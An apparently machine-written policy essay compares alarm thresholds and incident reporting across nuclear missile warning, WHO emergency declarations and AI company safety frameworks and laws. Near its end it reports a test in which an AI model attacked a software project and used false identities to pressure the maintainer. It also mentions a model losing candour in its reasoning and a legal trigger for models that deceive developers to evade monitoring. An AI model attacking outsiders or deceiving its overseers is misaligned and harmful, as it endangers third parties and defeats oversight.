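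Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war, but GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements can be right if GAO meant steps such as sending up aircraft. Starting a bomber's engines is easy to reverse, and Hart and Goldwater considered it prudent. They were more worried about whether officers could have recognised a real attack that began while still tracing the false data.

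#### September 1983

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely reported one American missile launch and then four more, because sunlight reflected from high clouds looked like burning rocket motors. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he had what he called a "funny feeling" in his gut, according to Gizmodo. He also thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and Soviet radars never confirmed the launches.

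Petrov's job was to judge the warning before it went to his superiors. Gizmodo credits him with deciding not to launch a counterattack, but he did not have the authority to make that decision. His judgment still mattered because his superiors would have had only minutes to decide and might have trusted a confirmed warning.

#### January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. It was a Black Brant XII, which scientists had launched to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crew. The alert went as far as President Boris Yeltsin before operators could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

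*Route to Armageddon* (Postol, 2022) explains that a single rocket could seem threatening because a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere could blind an early-warning radar before a larger attack. Petrov's reasoning that a real attack would involve more than a few missiles would have been less reassuring in 1995, when a single missile fitted a plausible plan of attack. Operators need some idea of what a real attack would look like, but they can be wrong about it.

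#### Different thresholds for different responses

*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines American rules from 2011 that set two standards for missile warning. Regional commanders accept more false alarms to get warnings faster, because short-range missiles arrive quickly and the warnings mainly serve to protect troops. Warnings of an attack on the United States must be unambiguous, because the president might respond with nuclear weapons.

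In peacetime, an operator of the regional system must take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis, the site commander can reduce this to one. Bayes' rule gives some support for the change, since an attack is more likely in a crisis, so a given signal is more likely to be real. But leaders are also most likely to act on a false alarm during a crisis.

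### The WHO's emergency declaration

WHO's formal alarm, the declaration of a public health emergency of international concern, goes to 196 countries at once. The current criteria, in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024), define such an emergency as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response.

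The director-general decides whether to make the declaration, and must consider the affected country's information, the scientific evidence, the advice of an emergency committee of experts, and the risks to health, travel and trade. The committee's advice is not binding, and no particular number of cases or deaths triggers the declaration.

#### The 2009 flu pandemic

In June 2009 WHO used a separate influenza scale to declare a pandemic of H1N1 flu. The disease turned out to be mild for most people. Critics accused WHO of removing references to severity from its guidelines that April, which WHO denied (Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010)). WHO did delete a mention of enormous numbers of deaths from a web page about pandemics. Some suspected that drug companies, which stood to sell vaccines, had influenced the declaration.

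In its preliminary report, a committee reviewing these charges cleared WHO of malfeasance but criticised it for doing too little to clear up the confusion about the definition, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Nears Final Review Of WHO Performance On H1N1 Pandemic* (2011). This verdict seems fair. The influenza scale measured how widely a virus had spread, and H1N1 had reached every continent where people live. But many people understood the declaration as a prediction of mass death, and by that standard it was a false alarm.

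#### January 2020

WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 to discuss the new coronavirus. By the second day, China had 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths, and the virus was spreading between people. Half of the members wanted WHO to declare an international emergency, according to the committee's chair, Didier Houssin (quoted in Down To Earth's *'Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet'*, 2020). WHO (2020) reports that several members thought it was too early, given the "restrictive and binary nature" of the declaration. The committee advised WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert.

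The committee met again on 30 January (WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2020)), and the director-general declared an emergency that day. By then China had 7,711 confirmed cases, about 14 times as many as a week earlier. When cases grow that fast, a committee that waits for clearer evidence will usually get it, but will lose a lot of lead time. These figures don't show what governments could have done with the extra week.

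#### A higher tier

WHO's members have since added a tier called a pandemic emergency, which took effect on 19 September 2025 (WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025)). For the director-general to declare one, an international emergency must involve a communicable disease and meet all four of these conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
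- It is exceeding those states' capacity to treat people, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, fair and stronger international action that involves the whole of government and society.

In January 2020, the committee asked for a step below a full emergency, but the new tier sits above the old one. WHO publishes risk ratings that partly fill this gap. However, the director-general can issue formal temporary recommendations only after declaring an emergency, and even these are not binding.

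The new tier was first tested on 17 May 2026, when WHO declared the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency (*Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026). The director-general made the declaration before convening the emergency committee, which Anderson (2026), in *WHO*, notes had never happened before. The committee agreed with both decisions two days later (*First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola*, WHO, 2026). WHO rated the risk as very high for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, high for Uganda and the region, and low elsewhere.

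Only ten cases had been confirmed at the time, eight in Ituri and two in the Ugandan capital, Kampala. WHO inferred a much larger outbreak from several kinds of evidence. Eight of the first 13 samples were positive, even though they came from various areas. Ituri had also reported 246 suspected cases and unusual clusters of deaths. The two patients in Kampala had both travelled from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and had no apparent link to each other, which would be unlikely if few people there were infected.

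This evidence was independent enough that WHO's declaration did not depend on one mistaken case. The statement originally listed a confirmed case in Kinshasa, but a second test was negative and WHO corrected the text the same day.

The new tier may have helped officials decide quickly in 2026, because they could declare an emergency without implying a pandemic. But they may also have acted quickly because Ebola is a known and very deadly disease, and there was no approved vaccine against this species. One case is not enough to tell how much each of these factors mattered.

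On 18 August the committee again advised that the Ebola outbreak was an emergency but not a pandemic emergency (WHO, *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola*, 2026). An outbreak that remains largely in one country can kill thousands of people and stay below the top tier. People who read the tiers as a scale of severity could therefore be misled, as they were in 2009.

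### Capability thresholds at AI companies

AI companies set their alarm thresholds in documents known as safety frameworks. Anthropic calls its framework the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI has a *Preparedness Framework*, and Google DeepMind has a *Frontier Safety Framework*. Each describes abilities that would require stronger protections. In 2025 their main thresholds for biological weapons read roughly as follows:

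| Company | Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon |
| OpenAI | High | Give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI | Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human help |
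| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift 1 | Significantly help an actor with few resources, so that causing mass casualties becomes substantially easier |

OpenAI's choice of 2021 as a baseline is sensible. If testers instead compared each model with the tools already available, a series of small improvements could add up to a large danger without any one model crossing the threshold.

Nobody has put numbers on "significantly", "meaningful" or "substantially", so somebody has to judge whether an evaluation score amounts to meaningful help. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave that decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, the company's leaders decided, and a board committee oversaw the process. Outside testers could supply evidence but had no vote.

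The people who decide whether to sound the alarm therefore run the company that would bear the cost. Missile warning and disease control both have some protection against this conflict of interest. Hart and Goldwater recommended that the officers who determine whether an attack is under way not also be responsible for the response. WHO asks members of its emergency committee to disclose any financial or professional connections that might affect their advice.

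#### Thresholds crossed on precaution

Anthropic and OpenAI were among the companies that added protections as a precaution in 2025. In May, Anthropic added them to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model met the CBRN-3 description. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could not for this one. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer, as High in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

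This sets a lower alarm threshold when a company's tests are poor, because poor tests can rule out very little. But if its testers take weak results as reassurance, the company may wrongly believe it has ruled out a danger.

Google DeepMind makes the margin explicit by setting an alert threshold below each dangerous level. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. The company concluded that a model might reach the dangerous level in the foreseeable future, so it began testing more often and sped up its work on protections. This resembles the early stages of missile warning, when officials respond to a doubtful signal by holding a conference and making some minor preparations.

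#### Thresholds that moved

Companies can also change their thresholds. The Business Times opinion piece *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* says that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competition grew.

Several changes to the published frameworks fit this description. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a category that could trigger its strongest protections. It also said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers its stronger security had to protect against, leaving out some sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it dropped a commitment to stop training when its protections were not ready, and made any delay depend partly on whether it was ahead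 of its competitors.

Changing a threshold can improve it. Companies wrote the earliest versions before they had much experience with such tests, and some descriptions were probably too vague or too strict. In 2025 Anthropic also added new thresholds, and Google DeepMind added one for harmful manipulation. A change is more worrying when a company loosens a threshold just as a model is about to reach it, because outsiders cannot tell whether the company is correcting a mistake or making an excuse. The same doubt would arise if missile officers redefined an attack while their display showed incoming missiles.

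### Should warnings err towards alarm?

Using Bayes' rule to calculate the chance that an alarm is true requires a base rate, and nobody has one for severe AI dangers. The result depends heavily on that rate. With the sensor described at the start of this section, that chance is 1% if the danger is present in one case out of 10,000, 50% if it is present in one out of 100, and 92% if it is present in one out of ten.

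The historical record does little to narrow down the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe. Three years without one would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any yearly chance up to about 63%. That calculation also assumes a constant risk, which is implausible while the models keep changing. The Business Times cites computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that advanced AI ends humanity within 30 years, but this is a personal judgement that isn't based on observed frequencies.

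The argument for erring towards alarm rests on costs. Let $C$ be the cost of acting on a false alarm and $B$ the net benefit of acting on a true one. Acting is worthwhile if

$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{alarm}) > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

If $B$ is 1,000 times as large as $C$, acting makes sense whenever the chance exceeds about 0.1%. An alarm that is false 99 times out of 100 still means a 1% chance, ten times that threshold. Extra protections on an AI model cost fairly little compared with a biological attack, so this argument supports the precautionary decisions of 2025. The argument holds even when the base rate is very uncertain, as long as the rate is not extremely low.

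Critics of a low threshold can reply that $C$ is larger than it looks. It includes harm to legitimate users, such as biologists whose questions a model refuses to answer, and loss of trust, as when BioWatch's false positives made local officials doubt the system. Repeated false alarms can also make operators careless. After the alarm of November 1979, Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about handling them disturbed him.

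Once a company, as a precaution, treats every new model as High, the label no longer distinguishes models that might help a novice from models that certainly would. Any further warning has to come from the next level up, which companies have had less practice testing for.

In nuclear warning, a false alarm can itself cause the catastrophe. If the response is a missile launch, $C$ is about as large as $B$, so the formula requires a probability of around one half, and a higher one once we account for doubt that a launch would prevent anything. If the response is to start a bomber's engines, $C$ is little more than fuel and lost sleep. The case for erring towards alarm is therefore strong for minor, reversible steps and weak for drastic ones, so the two need different thresholds. An AI company can reasonably add protections as soon as it cannot rule out a severe capability. A government considering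 forcing a widely used model off the market should first seek a second test, with different testers, tasks and methods, so that a flaw in one test is unlikely to affect the other.

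## Getting those who know to report

The people who learn of a danger first often have the most to lose from announcing it. The managers of a damaged reactor, a government with a new disease on its territory and a company whose AI model has attacked somebody can expect blame and heavy losses once the news is out. If they keep the evidence to themselves, nobody else can compare it with an alarm threshold.

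Roughly, silence pays if

$$R > qF$$

where $R$ is the cost of reporting, $F$ is the cost of being caught hiding the problem and $q$ is the chance of being caught. Suppose a company expects to lose $50 million in sales if it reports an incident, and $200 million if somebody else exposes it later. If the chance of exposure is 10%, silence has an expected cost of only $20 million.

Governments can change this calculation in three ways. A legal duty to report, with penalties, raises $F$. A second channel that doesn't depend on the company raises $q$, and at a 30% chance of exposure, silence would cost an expected $60 million. Protection from punishment lowers $R$. The formula leaves out conscience, which matters a great deal for individual employees, because they may lose their careers by speaking up and hardly anyone will ever find out what they knew if they stay silent.

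### Chernobyl and the 1986 convention

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not tell other countries. On the morning of 28 April, a worker set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark power plant in Sweden, about 1,100 km away. Staff first suspected a leak at their own plant, but other Swedish stations were finding the same contamination, and the wind had come from the Soviet Union. When Swedish diplomats asked Soviet officials, they at first denied knowing of any accident. Soviet television announced the accident at 9 p.m. that day, nearly 68 hours after the explosion.

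Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the explosion. If an accident releases radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety, the state where it happened must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the accident's time, place and nature. The convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty.

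In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Researchers traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant, but Russia denied an accident there and no state notified the International Atomic Energy Agency of one. Monitoring had also exposed the Chernobyl release in 1986, but that time the Soviet Union admitted the accident. Independent monitoring can therefore make an accident pointless to hide without leading anyone to explain it.

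### SARS and the 2005 health regulations

The earliest known SARS patient fell ill in southern China in November 2002. China first reported the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) on 11 February 2003, nearly three months later and one day after ProMED published a reader's question about deaths in Guangzhou. Even then, China had no legal duty to report, because the international rules in force covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

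Official figures remained misleading. In early April the health minister said Beijing had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, wrote to the media that a single military hospital had 60. *Time* magazine published his account, and on 20 April the government dismissed the minister and raised Beijing's count to 339.

WHO's member states adopted new International Health Regulations in 2005. A government must now assess any unusual health event by answering four questions:

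- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. A few diseases, including SARS and smallpox, always require notification. The regulations allow up to 48 hours to assess an urgent report, so a country can take up to three days to notify WHO after its national authorities receive the report.

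The International Health Regulations let WHO act on unofficial reports, but it must first ask the country concerned to verify them. If the country refuses to cooperate, WHO may share what it knows with other governments when the risk justifies it. WHO can also keep a source's identity confidential in justified cases, so a doctor or journalist can report without having to trust that government.

These powers helped at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, though China took about 48 hours to answer WHO's first request, when the rules allowed 24. On 3 January 2020, the day China replied, police in Wuhan made the doctor Li Wenliang sign a reprimand for warning his colleagues about the new disease. The regulations bind governments but do little for a doctor whose own government wants him to keep quiet.

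### What South Africa got for reporting

South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus to WHO on 24 November 2021, 15 days after the earliest confirmed sample was collected. Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries the next day, and the United States and many other countries soon imposed their own restrictions. The South African government complained that these countries were punishing it for its skill at genetic sequencing.

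Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November 2021, before South Africa reported the variant, so it had already spread abroad when other countries imposed travel bans. The bans may still have slowed its arrival in some countries, but a government that finds the next variant will remember that South Africa faced them after reporting. The International Health Regulations require countries to justify such measures to WHO but set no penalty for those that cannot.

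American aviation shows how to reduce the personal risk of reporting. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misread an approach instruction, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but nobody had told pilots at other airlines. The government then set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976 because pilots were unlikely to confide in the regulator that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names from the reports. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days normally escape a fine or suspension, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

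Punishing candour can reduce it even in AI models, as Google found when it accidentally penalised what one wrote in its reasoning.

### What AI developers must report

The California Legislature's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of frontier models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights without authorisation, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
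- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, leads to actual harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four triggers. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

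The European Union has separate reporting rules for AI models and for systems built with them. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets fixed deadlines for these reports. Companies that make or operate high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, report to national authorities.

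| Rules | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | The four kinds of incident above | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | Anonymised totals each year from 2027 |
| New York | Same | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the police or a similar authority for an imminent risk | Anonymised totals each year from 2028 |
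| EU code, for models | Serious incidents | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | No duty to publish reports |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National authorities | No duty to publish reports |

Both states exempt the individual reports from their public records laws. In Europe, signatories of the code must also update their reports every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then send a final report within 60 days. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

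*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found no other jurisdiction that required reports of AI incidents as of May 2026. It also points out that European reports go to different offices, which have no duty to combine them.

#### When the clock starts

California's 15-day deadline is long by the standards of disease control, where the 7-1-7 target allows one day for notification. None of the AI deadlines covers detection. California's period starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that does not look for incidents may never have to report one. New York's rule is somewhat harder to avoid, because its 72 hours can also start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

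The European code tries to widen what companies notice. Signatories have to follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report problems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). This could matter a lot, since people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in a study of generative AI cloud services cited in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). California and New York also accept reports from the public, but require officials to review only those from developers.

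#### Penalties

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for failing to report an incident. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In both states, these fines apply only to large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but do not face these fines if they fail to.

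A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue limit, and far less for the largest developers, so it adds almost nothing to $F$ in the formula. Lawsuits and public anger after a cover-up would probably cost much more. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its powers to enforce these rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, 2025).

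The Commission has also tried to reduce $R$ by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this with European data protection law, under which reporting a breach does not automatically lead to sanctions, but adds that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

#### Employees as a second channel

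California's law also protects some employees who report dangers. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give each person who uses it monthly updates on the response. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

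These provisions cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report violations of the law, and a model may be dangerous even if no one has broken the law. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on the state's general employment law.

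### Near misses

A near miss is an event in which an AI system could have caused harm but did not. As the aviation example shows, reports of near misses are valuable because they can reveal a hazard before it kills anyone, and because near misses are usually much more common than accidents.

The AI laws mostly leave out near misses. Of California's four triggers for reporting, only deception by a model does not require harm. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident, even though the thieves could use the model for years. The European code is better because its five-day deadline covers theft of weights. It also defines a near miss, but a near miss alone does not start any of its deadlines. Sidhu and colleagues found that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses,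 unlike older high-risk industries.

Few governments have made up for this in other ways. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

An incident in July 2026 shows how much the current rules can miss. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which evaluates models for the British government, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. The institute and Anthropic published investigations in October, two to four months later. That interval includes the time taken to notice the attack, investigate it and write up the findings.

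None of the laws in the table seems to have required a report. California's deception trigger applies when a model deceives its own developer, and here the target was an outsider. Its other triggers require harm, as do most of the European ones, and New York's act was not yet in force. The public learned the details because both organisations chose to publish them. The event happened during a test, when people had good reason to examine what the model had done. In ordinary use, the same behaviour could go unnoticed for much longer, and the company that found it might have less reason to publish.

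### Disclosing an ability before anyone uses it

Incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong. For dangerous capabilities, a report from whoever first finds that a model has one would be more useful. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system for such reports, loosely based on how security researchers handle software flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, so the maker has time to fix it before the public finds out.

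The proposal has three roles. A finder discovers the ability and reports it to a coordinator. The finder might be a company employee, a government evaluator, a hired tester or an independent researcher. The coordinator is a government office that collects the reports, judges how urgent they are and passes the important ones to defenders. The defenders, mainly government agencies and AI companies, then check the threat and prepare for it.

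Suppose a company finds before release that its model can break into the control systems of power stations. It tells the coordinator, which alerts the agency responsible for energy. The agency and the company use the same ability to find the weak points and help operators repair them, and the company delays the release until the repairs are finished.

*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), a shorter version for Congress, estimated that the coordinator would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. That is $8,000 to $80,000 per report, which is cheap if even one of them prevents a serious attack. The paper called for a lead agency for each type of danger, with the most severe threats going to the president and the National Security Council.

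O'Brien and colleagues name several obstacles to reporting. People who discover a dangerous ability may keep quiet because they fear leaking trade secrets or attracting regulation, and an independent researcher may publish a dangerous finding online because there is no obvious place to send it. Many of the experts they interviewed also thought that definitions of a dangerous ability were too vague. Companies might then report too little, or report everything to avoid liability and overwhelm the coordinator with reports.

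The comparison with software flaws is also imperfect because those flaws are usually easier to fix. A program's maker can release an update, but nobody can update every copy of an AI model that people have already downloaded, and preparing for a new biological threat can take years. Private disclosure still gives defenders a head start, but for some abilities that head start may be far too short.

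#### The lost federal duty

The proposal built on an existing reporting duty. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the Commerce Department. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to strengthen this duty and make someone responsible for acting on the reports. Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that the next administration might overturn it, and suggested voluntary agreements as a fallback. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, relies on voluntary cooperation.

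State law has replaced part of what was lost. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. New York will require the same. These requirements are the closest American law comes to a duty to report a dangerous ability before anyone has used it, and they can cover unreleased models.

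But neither state has a network of defenders ready to receive the summaries. California's law explicitly lets officials forward incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government, but that provision does not mention the quarterly summaries. New York's act allows its office to forward both. An emergency office that learns of a new biological capability would need a quick way to tell biological weapons experts, most of whom work elsewhere.

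### Why raw incident counts mislead

Until official reports accumulate, researchers have to rely on public databases, which collect incidents mainly from the news. The AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. A rising count can look like a warning, but it combines three things:

$$\text{reported incidents} = \text{use} \times \text{harm per use} \times \text{share reported}$$

Suppose use of AI doubles, harm per use falls by 20% and the share of incidents that journalists cover rises by 50%. The number of reported incidents then rises by a factor of $2 \times 0.8 \times 1.5 = 2.4$, even though the technology has become safer.

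A single entry can also distort the total. Mengesha and colleagues looked for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They counted two cases of harm in 2024, from two matching entries, and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, from 12 entries. Most of the jump came from entries that summarised many cases at once, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Three of the other entries described safety tests. The researchers therefore recommend estimating harm and use separately, comparing how fast each is growing, and not classifying the trend when the evidence is too weak.

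#### Stages borrowed from public health

During an epidemic, health officials rarely know the true number of infections, but they can often tell whether a disease is spreading, stable or in decline. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, apply this idea to AI with six stages:

| Stage | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, which does not prove that none has happened |
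| Rare occurrence | Incidents appear now and then |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use |
| Endemic, unmitigated | Incidents settle at a high rate, and controls have made little difference |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm |
| Rare, mitigated | Controls work and incidents are infrequent |

The method first corrects for late reports, then divides the count by a measure of use and adjusts for media attention. Statistical software suggests a stage, and a panel of experts decides. The response depends on the stage, from simple monitoring at the start to mandatory reporting and audits later.

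Self-driving cars allow an unusually good check, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and to report the miles driven each year. Abraham and colleagues applied the same six stages to these official records and to 75 incidents from the news-based database. The two sources put the same month in the same stage only 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. A standard measure of agreement, which is zero for chance and one for a perfect match, gives

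$$\kappa = \frac{0.153 - 0.097}{1 - 0.097} \approx 0.06$$

The database contained no incidents for 54% of the months, although companies had reported at least one collision in each of those months. Late news coverage did not explain the mismatch, since shifting the two series relative to each other by up to six months made little difference.

The number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while the number per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the incidents were due to more driving rather than worse safety. That is plausible, but the fall was not statistically significant ($p = 0.27$), so the cars may not have become any safer.

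The researchers then read the news reports themselves, using what they knew about the industry. They picked out Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the expansion of its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in October 2023. Their reading matched two important shifts in the official data that the software had missed. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the same researchers had also analysed the official data. A panel that had never seen those data would provide better evidence.

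Their second case, deepfakes, has no official record to check against. After adjustments, the data suggested that the risk had risen in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. That would be a valuable early warning, but the researchers link the rise to two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, that came out only in 2023, so either the date or the explanation is probably wrong.

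The new state laws will not supply the missing denominators. California's incident form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model, but not how widely the model was being used. If the state's yearly total rises from two incidents to five, readers will not be able to tell whether models have become more dangerous, more widely used or better monitored. For events this rare and severe, a careful investigation of each one would be more useful than the total, but the public will see only an anonymised summary.

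## What governments do once warned

Most governments did little for a month after WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), a review requested by WHO's member states, calls February 2020 "a lost month".

On the day of the declaration, countries outside China had confirmed only 98 cases. WHO's emergency committee said that governments could still stop the virus if they found and isolated patients early, traced contacts and promoted social distancing. By 11 March, when WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic, the number outside China had reached about 37,000. Confirmed cases had doubled roughly every five days, although wider testing accounts for part of the rise. Many governments acted only after this second announcement, even though the January declaration was already WHO's highest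 alert and the word "pandemic" had no legal meaning in the International Health Regulations at the time.

The Panel offers two explanations. Many governments did not understand how serious the threat was or know how to respond, and while the danger remained uncertain, waiting seemed less harmful than acting. Better sensors would do little about the second problem, because closing borders does harm immediately, while the harm from waiting appears weeks later, when the outbreak may be too large to contain.

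### Why some governments moved in January

Taiwan contacted WHO on 31 December 2019, after its disease control agency saw reports of the leaked notices from Wuhan. That day, officials began boarding flights from the city to check passengers for symptoms. On 20 January, a day before Taiwan confirmed its first case, the government activated a central command for epidemics that it had planned after SARS.

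After MERS killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, parliament changed the law so that regulators could approve tests quickly in an emergency and health officials could trace contacts through phone and bank card records. On 27 January 2020, when the country had four confirmed cases of COVID-19, a related disease, officials called test makers to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station and promised them fast approval. Regulators approved the first test eight days later.

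Emergency powers can also slow a response. The United States declared a public health emergency on 31 January 2020, which meant that hospital and university laboratories needed special authorisation for tests they had developed themselves. The government's own test kits were faulty, but regulators did not relax the rule until 29 February. Plans and laws on paper were evidently a poor guide to what a government would do. In October 2019, about two months before the outbreak came to light, the Global Health Security Index had ranked the United States first in the world for preparedness and Britain second.

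Recent experience of epidemics seems to have mattered more. The Panel found that SARS had left governments in east and south-east Asia with clear chains of command and new central agencies, and that countries with experience of Ebola also set up coordination quickly. The Panel chose its 28 countries partly for their good or bad results, which makes it easy to see too much of a pattern in what the successful ones shared. New Zealand does not fit the pattern well. It had almost no experience of SARS and acted mainly in March, but the virus arrived late and the outbreak stayed small.

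Some governments that decided to act lacked the means. In early February WHO warned of delays of four to six months for masks and protective suits, and countries had run down the stockpiles they built after the 2009 flu pandemic. Vaccine development went much better. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a non-profit launched in 2017 to fund research on epidemic diseases, was sponsoring some of the first COVID-19 vaccine candidates by 20 January, ten days before WHO's declaration, when the world had fewer than 600 cases. The coalition already had the task and the money, so it did not have to wait for agreement that there was an emergency.

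### The Mythos warning and the June order

In April 2026 a private company, Anthropic, warned that its new model, Mythos, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). Human researchers had missed some of these flaws for decades. An attacker with the same model could presumably find them too.

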